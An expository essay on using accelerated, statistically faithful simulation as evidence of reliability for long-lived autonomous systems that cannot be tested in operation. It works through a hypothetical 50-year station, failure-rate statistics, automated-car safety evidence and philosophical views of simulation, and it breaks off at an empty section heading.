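# Simulation as the main evidence for systems that cannot be tested in operation

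## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Simulation-based assurance means judging whether a machine is reliable enough to use by computing how a model of it behaves, instead of running the machine and counting its failures. It matters most for autonomous systems, which act without a person at the controls, and especially for those that must run for decades or almost never fail. Makers of automated cars already rely on it. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes simulation as the de facto way to test driving software, because road tests are severely limited by time, resources and law. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says simulation is also used to assess the safety of systems in accident conditions that nobody can test.

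Some autonomous systems have long lives and cannot be tested in operation. The strongest form of the claim is that, before such a system goes into use, accelerated and statistically faithful simulation may be the only evidence of how the whole system will behave over its whole life. "Accelerated" covers any method that yields more simulated operating time, or more simulated failures, per hour of computing. "Statistically faithful" means that the simulation reproduces the real frequencies of stated events within a stated error, which can be measured in several ways. The simulation need not reproduce any single history.

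The word "only" in the claim applies to the whole system, because engineers can still put a battery in a cold chamber or look up storm records and feed the results into the simulation. Some writers on AI and robotics make a milder claim. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which deals with groups of interacting AI agents, calls simulations "possibly the best" tool before deployment, then lists reasons why their results may not carry over. For robots, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks evaluators to account for the simulator's own error. It also recommends combining simulation with staged tests on real machines, which assumes there is a real machine to test.

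The claim has two weak points. One is the rare-event tail, the part of a probability distribution that holds extreme outcomes absent or nearly absent from the data. For example, a simulation of 50 years needs a probability for the worst storm in a thousand years, and someone has to supply it. The other is unmodelled coupling, a real dependence between parts, or between the system and its surroundings, that the simulator omits. Waste heat from a radio, for instance, might slowly dry out the seal of the pump next to it. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) ranks interfaces between simulators that run together third among the obstacles to trusting evidence from artificial test environments, and confidence about rare events fourth. The interface problem is closely related to unmodelled coupling.

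### One run and many runs

As a hypothetical example, a single autonomous station must work for 50 years with no visits and no deliveries of spare parts. Its owners will accept at most a 1% chance of losing it in that time.

A simulator is a program that computes how a modelled system and its modelled surroundings behave over time. *Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives a narrow definition of such a program as one that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. Suppose each step in the station's simulation is one hour. The program begins with a new station and a full battery. It draws the first hour's weather at random from a table of weather frequencies, works out how much power comes in, and adjusts the battery's charge. It adds a little wear to each part and draws at random whether any of them breaks.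 Then it feeds the control software the readings that the sensors would give, applies the software's response, and moves on to the next hour. The run ends after about 438,000 steps, when the 50 years are over, or earlier if the station stops working for good. One run might end in year 31, when a pump seizes during a week of low power.

That single history is nearly worthless as a forecast, since nobody expects the real pump to seize in year 31. With fresh random draws, the next run may end with the station in good condition. The useful result is the number of losses over many runs. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* calls this method Monte Carlo simulation and describes it as a large number of random draws from defined probability distributions, which together yield outputs representative of the system's random behaviour.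 Ten thousand full-length runs amount to 500,000 years of station life. If 100 of them end in a loss, the estimated chance of loss is 1%. That estimate depends on the probability distributions, which people define.

### The failure rate that the station must meet

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. If 1,000 pumps run for 1,000 hours each and two of them fail, the estimated rate is two per million pump-hours. *Assessing Product Reliability*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term more narrowly, as the rate at a given moment among units that have survived so far. It uses a different term, the rate of occurrence of failures, for things that are repaired. NIST's narrower definition of failure rate fits the station because nobody repairs it after a loss.

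A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions it applies to. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a program's "operational profile" as the inputs it receives in use and their relative frequencies. For a whole system, the operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations it meets in use. The station's profile might be 95% of its hours in calm weather, 4% in high wind and 1% in storms. The same station would have a different failure rate in a place with twice as many storms.

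The station's requirement now follows in two lines. For a constant failure rate λ, NIST's *Exponential* gives the probability of surviving to time t as R(t) = e^(−λt). The owners want R to be at least 0.99 at 50 years:

e^(−50λ) = 0.99

λ = −ln(0.99) / 50 = 0.01005 / 50 ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ per year

A 1% probability of failure over 50 years corresponds to a constant failure rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, with 8,766 hours in a year. (Dividing 1% by 50 gives almost the same annual rate, because the exponential curve is close to a straight line at such small probabilities.) The mean time to failure is the reciprocal of the rate, about 5,000 years, but this is not a prediction that the station would last that long.

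Musa and Ackerman illustrate a software target with a probability of at least 0.995 of running 1,000 processor hours without failure. This is equivalent to a failure rate of 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 220 times the rate allowed for the station. NIST's standard example of a part too reliable to measure easily is the memory chip, which has a failure rate in parts per million per thousand hours. The entire station has to achieve 23 parts per million per thousand hours.

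The derivation assumes a constant failure rate, so a station that has survived 48 years is no more likely to fail in the next year than a new one. NIST points out that the exponential distribution is the only one with this property. It suits the long flat middle of the bathtub curve, in which the failure rate starts high, falls, stays level for most of the product's life and then climbs as materials wear out. The model works well when neither early failures nor wear-out is a concern, but wear-out is a concern over 50 years without maintenance.

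NIST gives the example of a car fuel pump that becomes more likely to fail as it ages, and calculates that about 30% of such pumps fail within five years. The same formula gives only about 3% for the first year. Someone who observed only that year and assumed a constant failure rate would predict about 15% over five years, half of NIST's figure.

The station's target failure rate still holds if the station ages, as long as it is read as an average. NIST defines an average failure rate over an interval and notes that it can serve as a target. A 99% chance of reaching 50 years means an average of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ per year, whatever the pattern of wear. But with ageing, a good record in the early years is very little evidence about the late ones. Suppose that the station only just meets its requirement and that its accumulated risk grows with the cube of its age. It would then fail at a twenty-fifth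 of the target rate in its first decade and at about three times the target rate in its last year.

For software, Musa and Ackerman apply the constant-rate model only where both the program and its operational profile stay unchanged, as in their example of software permanently installed in a computer terminal. A station that receives software updates, or whose climate drifts, fails that condition even before any part has worn.

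### Sampling error and simulator bias

An estimate from simulation can be wrong in two ways, and the arithmetic keeps them apart. Let the simulated probability be the fraction of losses that the program would produce if it ran forever. Then:

estimate − real probability = (estimate − simulated probability) + (simulated probability − real probability)

Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the simulated probability, and it shrinks with more runs. For example, a fair coin can easily land heads in 70% of ten flips, but is very unlikely to do so in 70% of 10,000 flips. Simulator bias is the difference between the simulated and the real probability. More runs do not reduce it, just as weighing a parcel repeatedly does not correct a scale that reads a kilogram light.

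Suppose the station's simulated chance of loss is 1% but its real chance is 3%, because storms are more frequent than the weather table indicates.

| Runs | Expected losses | Typical sampling error (percentage points) | Simulator bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | −2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | −2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | −2 |

Each hundredfold increase in runs cuts the sampling error by a factor of ten. NIST gives the same rule for reliability data generally, that precision improves with the square root of the number of failures observed. A million runs would give the owners a very precise estimate of 1.00%, but the station would still be three times as likely to fail as they had agreed to accept.

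Simulator bias is close to what the National Academies call "model discrepancy", the difference between a model and the true physical system. According to their glossary, this discrepancy is sometimes the dominant source of uncertainty in a prediction and is difficult to estimate without relevant physical observations. Such observations are scarce for a system that nobody can try out. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* offers a crude remedy, which is to multiply the simulated failure rate by a safety factor n to get a likely real rate. With n = 10, the station's simulated chance of loss would have to be about 0.1%. The simulation runs provide no information about what n should be.

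### Verification and validation

Practitioners divide the checking of a simulator into verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the model it is meant to solve. Validation checks that the model represents the real system well enough for a stated purpose. Schwer (2005), in *Verification and validation in computational solid mechanics and the ASME Standards Committee*, borrows a shorter version from the engineer Patrick Roache, in which verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations".

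Schwer's example is an aircraft wing. An engineer wants to know how far the tip bends under a steady load and treats the wing as a simple beam. To verify the program, the engineer checks its results on beam problems with known answers. To validate the model, the engineer builds a small physical wing, or something with the relevant features of one, loads it and measures the bending. A program can pass every beam problem and still be wrong about the wing, because a real wing may not bend like a simple beam.

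For the station, verification might mean giving the simulated battery a constant drain and checking that it runs out at the hour calculated by hand. Where no exact answer exists, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes an indirect check, which is to use smaller steps and see whether the output stops changing much. If half-hour and hourly steps give noticeably different fractions of lost stations, the program is not yet solving its model accurately. Validation of the battery model would mean comparing it with a real battery that engineers have charged and drained in the cold.

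NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as the degree to which a model is accurate "from the perspective of the intended uses". A station model that is accurate enough to size the solar panels may therefore be useless for estimating a loss probability of 1%. NASA also defines a domain of validation, the region of inputs in which the model's responses compare well with a "referent". The referent may be the real system, a similar system, or a more detailed simulation, so an engineer can follow the definition without ever measuring the real system. A prediction outside the validated conditions is an extrapolation, though the National Academies concede that in practice it may be hard to tell whether a prediction is outside them. If the battery data cover only ten years, for example, predictions about the station's last forty years are extrapolations.

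Some philosophers object to the word "validation" because it may encourage overconfidence. ASME also warns that systems engineers use "verification" and "validation" differently. To them, verification usually means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets its users' needs.

### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

The 1% that the owners will accept could describe two different situations. In one, the engineers understand the station perfectly, and a storm destroys one such station in a hundred. In the other, they are 99% sure that a certain seal will hold for 50 years, but if it doesn't, every station of this design will fail. The odds of losing any single station are the same in both cases, but a better experiment could reduce only the doubt about the seal.

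NASA calls the variation inherent in a physical system aleatory uncertainty, which it describes as irreducible unless someone changes the system or how it operates. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, and more knowledge reduces it. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because the classification depends largely on what the analyst could find out and chooses to model. The National Academies, for example, count the toss of a die as aleatory even though enough information would, in principle, make it predictable.

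A simulator can separate chance from ignorance by running one loop inside another. The outer loop picks a value for something the engineers do not know, such as how fast the battery ages. The inner loop holds that value fixed, runs 10,000 histories that differ only by chance, and counts the losses. Repeating this with other values gives a range of loss probabilities, perhaps 0.3% if the battery ages slowly and 4% if it ages fast. More runs in the inner loop make each estimate more precise, but only better knowledge of batteries can narrow the range. The method also covers only unknowns that somebody has thought to express as a quantity. It would miss heat from the radio reaching the pump seal, for example, if nobody knew that this happened.

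## Why some systems cannot be tested in operation

The usual way to learn how often a machine fails is to run many copies and count the failures. Several obstacles can rule this out, and they have different remedies.

The required failure rate may be too low to observe. Civil aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in a trillion hours. Such low rates matter when many aircraft use the same system for decades. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies for 30 years with a system just meeting the aviation target still has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft probably carries many such systems.

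Testing more units helps measure a low failure rate, since 100 stations running for a year supply 100 station-years of data, but it does not shorten the wait for failures that come with age. A one-year trial of 100 stations would not reveal that a seal perishes in year 40, and a full trial would delay the owners' station by 50 years. Some systems, such as a space probe built for a single mission, will only ever have one unit, so results cannot be averaged across a fleet.

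Other systems cannot be tested in their real surroundings until launch. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give two examples from spaceflight. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had gone through expensive development and checking on the ground.

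Law or policy may forbid testing a system in operation, as the ban on nuclear tests does for warheads, or a single failure may be unacceptable. Engineers can send false alarms to a reactor's emergency shutdown system, but they will not let a reactor run out of control to see whether the system shuts it down. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the protection system of one proposed British reactor must fail on no more than one demand in a billion.

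The 50-year station is hard to test in operation because its failure rate is low, its lifetime is long and there is no second unit. If its site is remote enough, its surroundings are also unavailable for testing. Nobody forbids its owners to run trials, and they have already accepted a 1% chance of loss.

### The statistical argument

The argument that operation cannot supply the evidence in time has four premises:

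1. The requirement is a number. For the station, it is a failure rate λ of at most 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ per year.
2. The assessors know nothing about the system except how it behaved in trials.
3. The trials reproduce the operational profile, and λ stays constant.
4. The trials must end before the system goes into use, which leaves time for only a few unit-years.

The exponential survival formula, e^(−λT), also applies to a group of units if T is their combined running time. Suppose the owners build two prototype stations and run each for five years, which gives ten station-years. A design with 50 times the permitted failure rate would lose about 39% of its stations within 50 years, but it would still complete this trial without a loss about 90% of the time. Passing the trial is therefore very weak evidence that the design is good enough.

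A convincing trial would have to be long enough that a station at the limit of the requirement would probably fail it. The usual standard is 95% confidence, meaning that a station at or beyond the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / (2.01 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 14,900 station-years

That is equivalent to 298 stations each completing 50 years without a loss. The trial would also be harsh on the maker, because a design that exactly met the requirement would lose three stations on average and fail 19 times out of 20. A design would need to be more than four times better than the owners asked for to have an even chance of passing.

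Butler and Finelli at NASA made the argument for flight computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for failures. If testers replace each failed unit, the expected duration is D = μr/n, where μ is the mean time to failure, r is the number of failures wanted and n is the number of units on test. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission, μ is about 10¹⁰ hours. The table gives their results for a single failure and the same calculation for the station.

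| Units on test | Wait for one failure, flight system | Wait for one failure, station |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 5,000 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 50 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 6 months |

An estimate needs at least one failure, and an estimate based on only one would be very rough. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten of them. The last entry for the station holds only if the station does not age.

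Dropping the assumption of a constant failure rate makes the problem harder because testers would then have to estimate a separate rate for each age of the system, as Butler and Finelli point out. The only exception they allow is for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time.

### Why fixing faults does not shorten the wait

Testers normally repair each fault they find and continue testing, and the time between failures grows. A reliability growth model extrapolates from that trend to estimate the current failure rate, so it might seem that the model could show that a failure rate is very low without very long trials.

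Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one fault removed to 0.0008 with six removed. A straight line fits the logarithms of these numbers fairly well. A system that handles ten inputs a second and meets the 10⁻⁹ target needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the line reaches that level after 23 faults are removed. The 23rd fault would show up so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

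The underlying reason is that the faults that show up most often get repaired first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The station's permitted failure rate is also once in 5,000 years, so a single fault of that kind, if it destroyed the station whenever it appeared, would leave no room for failures caused by storms, batteries or pumps.

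### What a good record is worth to someone who knows nothing else

Confidence levels are an indirect answer to the owners' question, which is how likely the station is to last. Littlewood and Strigini answer it directly with Bayesian inference, a method that starts from a "prior" belief about an unknown quantity and updates it with data. They treat the failure rate as unknown and describe the prior belief by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is:

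R = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they use a version that reduces to a very simple formula (it corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0):

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running for another. After 10 years without failure, its chance of lasting 50 more is 10/60, or about 17%. To have a 99% chance of lasting 50 more, it would first need to run for 4,950 years without failure.

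The builders of a real station would know a good deal about batteries and pumps, so the 17% should not be read as a forecast for one. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can disagree over how to represent ignorance, but no reasonable choice removes a gap of several orders of magnitude. Prior belief could close the gap, but they show that an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

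### Cars: untestable before deployment

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied similar reasoning to automated cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The report's two best-known figures, 275 million miles and 8.8 billion miles, are answers to different questions.

The first figure is for showing that the cars' death rate is no higher than the benchmark. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death and C is the confidence wanted, the number of miles is:

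n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence (C), the required distance (n) is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. The same calculation gave 14,900 years for the station, and here too, a car that is only as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test.

Measuring the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would take 8.8 billion miles. Testers would need to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet about 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer to test. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

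Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries. When they wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of that project, has since driven far more with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) marked the first million, which it passed in January of that year. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had reached 271.3 million, with these crash rates:

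| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo had about three crashes in the most severe category, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. The company made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal safety regulator, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. The benchmark comes from the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study with a similar result, 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

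Waymo's driving record is good evidence about injuries on the streets where the company operates, but much weaker evidence about deaths. The total mileage is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a record without any deaths, and Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a precise comparison. The record also covers a limited range of conditions. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that the cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance, and Waymo acknowledges that its current cities get no appreciable snow.

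So "untestable" can mean "untestable before deployment". Waymo had to decide that its cars were ready before they had driven most of these miles, and it describes the road record as a check made afterwards. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of the evidence Waymo had at the time: just over 20 million autonomous miles on the road and more than 10 billion in simulation.

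The station has no equivalent of those later miles, because its mission is nearly over by the time its record is informative. Even if a station completed all 50 years, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no other knowledge would give only an even chance that an identical station would do the same.

### Evidence other than operation and simulation

Engineers know more than the operating record shows, and some of what they know does not come from simulation. This weakens the case for calling simulation the "only" evidence, which depends on assessors knowing nothing beyond that record.

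The station's makers can prove some things about its software, such as that the controller never runs both pumps when the battery is low. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini worried that a proof could contain mistakes, a problem that better tools have since reduced. They also worried that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. If the battery sensor freezes and reports a full charge, the proof remains valid, but both pumps run on a low battery. The makers should still use proofs, because they can remove a whole class of software faults, but no proof about the controller can give the probability that the seal lasts.

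Design margins work for the physical parts of a system. A mast built for winds twice as strong as any on record will probably survive ordinary storms. The method requires an identifiable stress, such as wind, and a structure that responds to it smoothly. Software usually meets neither condition. It tends to fail on an unusual combination of events, and there is no obvious way to build it twice as strong. Even the mast's margin depends on an estimate of the worst wind, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of rare events.

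Component tests are the most important source of evidence for the station, since engineers can buy hundreds of pumps even if they can build only one station. But the requirement becomes stricter when engineers divide it among the parts. Suppose the station has 20 essential parts, all of which must last 50 years. For a 99% chance that they all do, each part needs about a 99.95% chance. To show that for one type of part, with 95% confidence and no other knowledge, engineers would have to put about 6,000 copies through 50 years' worth of wear without a failure. Spare parts ease the requirement, but only to the extent that a part and its spare fail independently.

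Engineers also have to combine component results in a model before they can assess the whole station, and running that model over 50 years of weather is already simulation. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers often derive such a model directly from the design, so it omits whatever the designer overlooked.

If the station has predecessors, their record may help. Suppose a maker's last n products all met their requirements, and nothing else is known about its methods. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next one will too as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row give 92%, and 99% takes 98 in a row. The formula treats the new product as a member of the same family, although there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. Makers can improve their case by changing very little from one generation to the next. Even small changes can be risky, because reinforcing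 one part of a structure sometimes shifts the strain to another part that wasn't designed to take it.

Regulators have found other ways around the problem. For software in airliners, Western authorities accept good development practice without asking for a demonstrated failure probability. British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, were more cautious. Nobody could claim a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The station's designers could likewise add a simple backup controller that keeps the heaters on if the main one fails. The complicated software would then not need to be as reliable, though the designers would still have to justify 99% reliability for the whole station.

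Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held. They said that the numerical limit on what anyone can validate depends on the system and the evidence available, and denied that they had set a universal one, as some readers believed they had. Computing had by then become cheap enough to allow very extensive simulated testing, so the doubt was now about the equipment that runs the tests and the "oracle" that judges whether each result is correct.

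### Conservative Bayesian inference

Proofs, tests of individual parts and experience with earlier systems all give assessors some confidence before the system runs. Bayesian inference can combine that confidence with the operating record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify such a distribution, and if they choose one for convenience and the record contains few or no failures, its shape may largely determine the result.

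Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring assessors to state only what they can defend. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the assessors state a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal ε. They also state the less demanding limit p that they have to demonstrate. Many prior distributions fit the statement about θ and ε. The method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence that the system meets p.

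If the record contains no failures, the worst case is easy to picture. A good system is exactly as good as the goal and no better. A bad system is only just worse than p, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. After n miles or years without failure, the assessors can claim at least this much confidence:

confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

For cars, p can be set to the human death rate and the goal, ε, to a rate 100 times lower. Assessors who start out 90% sure that the cars meet this goal need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If they start out only 10% sure, they need 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles lies between the two, although their "confidence" refers to how often a car less safe than human drivers would pass the test, rather than to a degree of belief.

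A station whose assessors are 90% sure that it is 100 times better than required would need about 3,750 good station-years instead of 14,900. Ten good years would raise their confidence that the station meets the requirement from 90% to about 90.02%. The owners can use the method, but they would gain little from the station's own record.

It also shows how much more evidence is needed after a failure. Zhao and colleagues consider a case with 43 deaths, in which classical statistics would need about 5 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below the human one. Their conservative method, starting from 90% confidence in the goal, needs about 79 billion. Moving a system to new conditions also requires more evidence. Suppose 69 million miles in one city have justified 95% confidence there, and the company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If it is 99% sure that the second city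 is no more dangerous, it needs another 19 million miles. If it is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required. An owner who wants to rely on an earlier station in a milder climate should expect to need a similar amount of additional evidence.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can interrupt an automated car's driving and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. They show that a log which counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it conservatively.

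Zhao and colleagues list simulation among the possible sources of the starting confidence θ, along with verification of the car's safety subsystems. The method can therefore use simulation as an input rather than replace it, and any simulator bias that inflates θ carries over into the result.

### Staged deployment

The remaining premise is that trials must end before use begins. Developers of automated cars reject it by starting with a few vehicles and adding more as the record improves. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and work out how much confidence each stage justifies.

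They begin with a probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it has none, its design will never cause an accident, however long it runs. If it has one, an accident will happen sooner or later, and the calculation again assumes the worst case. The prior probability that the assessors need then depends only on the confidence they want and on the length of future operation as a multiple of past operation:

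| Future operation ÷ past operation | Prior needed for 90% confidence | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Suppose the developers' prior confidence justifies three times as much future operation as they have already completed. If one car runs for a month without an accident, they can run three cars the next month, and if those have no accidents either, nine the month after. The 13 car-months completed by then justify another 39, enough to run nine cars for a little over four months. The period covered is shorter if the fleet keeps growing. If the multiple is five and cars are added at a constant rate, a year of safe operation covers only about the next year and a half. But that may be long enough for the next decision, and the developers can stop expanding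 if something goes wrong.

If the station runs well for 10 years, the next 50 years are five times that period. According to the table, the owners would need a prior confidence of about 0.98 to be 99% sure that no design fault would cause a failure in those 50 years. That prior already justifies at least 98% confidence over any period before the station has run at all, so ten years of good operation would add about one percentage point. The calculation also leaves out physical failures, such as the worn pump or the perished seal.

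More importantly, the owners of a single station cannot install it in stages. If they planned 20 stations, they could install one, wait several years and then decide about the others. With only one, they are committed once they leave it on site. The closest substitute is a rehearsal, in which the finished station runs for perhaps two years beside the workshop. This would catch a gross fault, provided the workshop's surroundings were enough to trigger it. But it would give almost no statistical support for the next 50 years, a period 25 times as long as the rehearsal.

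The owners therefore have to gain nearly all their confidence in the station before it starts work, and such advance judgements can be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. The owners can draw on proofs, margins, part tests and any earlier stations. But unless one of those stations has already lasted 50 years in similar conditions, only a simulation can combine this evidence for the whole station over its whole life.

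## What kind of evidence a simulated run provides

The station's owners would need about 14,900 station-years without a loss to be 95% confident that the station meets their requirement. A fast simulator might produce that many overnight. Philosophers of science disagree about whether simulated years are evidence in the same sense as observed years. They have compared simulation to an experiment, an argument and a scientific instrument, and each comparison implies different conditions for trusting a simulated failure rate.

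### Simulation as experiment

Like experimenters, engineers who run a simulation set the starting conditions, change one thing at a time and analyse the outcomes statistically, and the outcomes often surprise them. The philosophers Norton and Suppe called simulation modelling "just another form of experimentation" (quoted in Beisbart 2017, *Are computer simulations experiments?*). They thought that running the program was a way of probing the real system, provided that certain formal relations held between the model, the physical system and the computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, hardly any real simulation meets such strict conditions, because nearly all simulations idealise and approximate.

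Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, defends a less demanding version, in which simulation studies are experiments on a material thing, the computer. Critics reply that a chemist handles the actual chemicals, while someone running a simulation handles only a model. But many ordinary experiments also use stand-ins, and Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, mention mice in cancer research and scale models of wings in wind tunnels. Parker holds that a stand-in has to resemble its target in the relevant respects, and a program may do that better than a physical object. For example, a good simulation of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any laboratory experiment could.

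Margaret Morrison starts instead from what physicists already call experiments. A particle detector supplies readings, but much of the work that follows is varying parameters and comparing values within a theoretical framework, which is also what people do with simulations. Anyone who denies that simulation can teach us about the world would then have to doubt much of particle physics. The argument works less well for the station, because the physicists start from readings of the particles they are studying, whereas the owners have no readings of stations lasting 50 years.

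If simulation is an experiment, the 14,900 simulated years test a model of the station, and the confidence calculation applies to that model. The owners still need a separate argument that the real station fails in the same ways and at the same rates, and running more simulations does not strengthen that argument.

Beisbart denies that simulations are experiments. An experimenter has to intervene on the system they want to learn about and observe that same system. The station's engineers want to learn about the station, but they intervene only on a computer. Beisbart proposes instead that a simulation can model a possible experiment. This fits the station well, because 10,000 runs model a trial of 10,000 stations, which nobody could carry out.

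### Simulation as argument

In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) distinguish gaining knowledge by discovery, which requires contact with the world, from gaining it by inference, which works out what follows from things already known or assumed. They class simulation as inference, even when it uses random draws.

Users of a simulation can't predict its random draws, but they already know the draws' probability distribution, which is all that matters. A roulette wheel, a Geiger counter and a deterministic algorithm that imitates chance will all give nearly the same final result. Beisbart and Norton illustrate this with the sum of all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Drawing just 10,000 of them at random and scaling up their sum will probably give an answer within 1.15% of the true one. The random draws shorten the arithmetic without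 revealing anything about the world.

They reconstruct several simulations as explicit arguments. The station's would run roughly as follows:

1. The weather table, the wear rates and everything else in the model are accurate, and the model omits nothing that matters.
2. Of 10,000 histories drawn at random from the model, 100 end in a loss.
3. The fraction of losses among so many random histories is very probably close to the model's own loss probability.
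4. Therefore the station's chance of loss is very probably close to 1%.

The computer does its work in step 2, and extra runs strengthen only step 3. A million simulated years contain many storms, but the owners can't learn from them how often storms occur, because that frequency came from the weather table. On this view, a simulated failure rate deserves exactly as much trust as step 1.

Ten thousand full-length runs take more than four billion steps, and no human could follow an argument of that length. Beisbart and Norton reply that an argument only has to obey the rules of logic, and mathematicians already accept proofs too long for anyone to take in. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* grants that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but denies that people use them as arguments or learn from them as they learn from arguments. It calls them "surrogate experiments",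 which people knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of thing. The choice between the two views makes little practical difference for a failure rate, since the owners must still justify the surrogate.

Parker (2020) argues in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* that people can learn something new from a simulation. A patient who hears from a reliable pathologist that a tumour is benign gains evidence, even without knowing what the pathologist saw. Parker calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. A simulation result can also be evidence of this kind. The station's battery chemist, meteorologist and control engineer each know part of what determines how long the station lasts, but none of them could say how often a cold spell, an old battery and a slow controller will combine to destroy it. All three can learn that from the simulator, although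 it contains only what they and their colleagues put in.

How much people learn from a simulated run depends on how reliable the simulator is. Parker's main example is a forecasting system that has predicted a city's summer temperatures to within a few degrees for years, so a meteorologist has good reason to believe its next forecast. Parker concedes that such cases are not the norm. Scientists often lack the data to test a simulator because the system it simulates is far away in space or time, or will operate in conditions unlike any so far. A station meant to operate for 50 years at a remote site has both problems.

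### Simulation as an instrument

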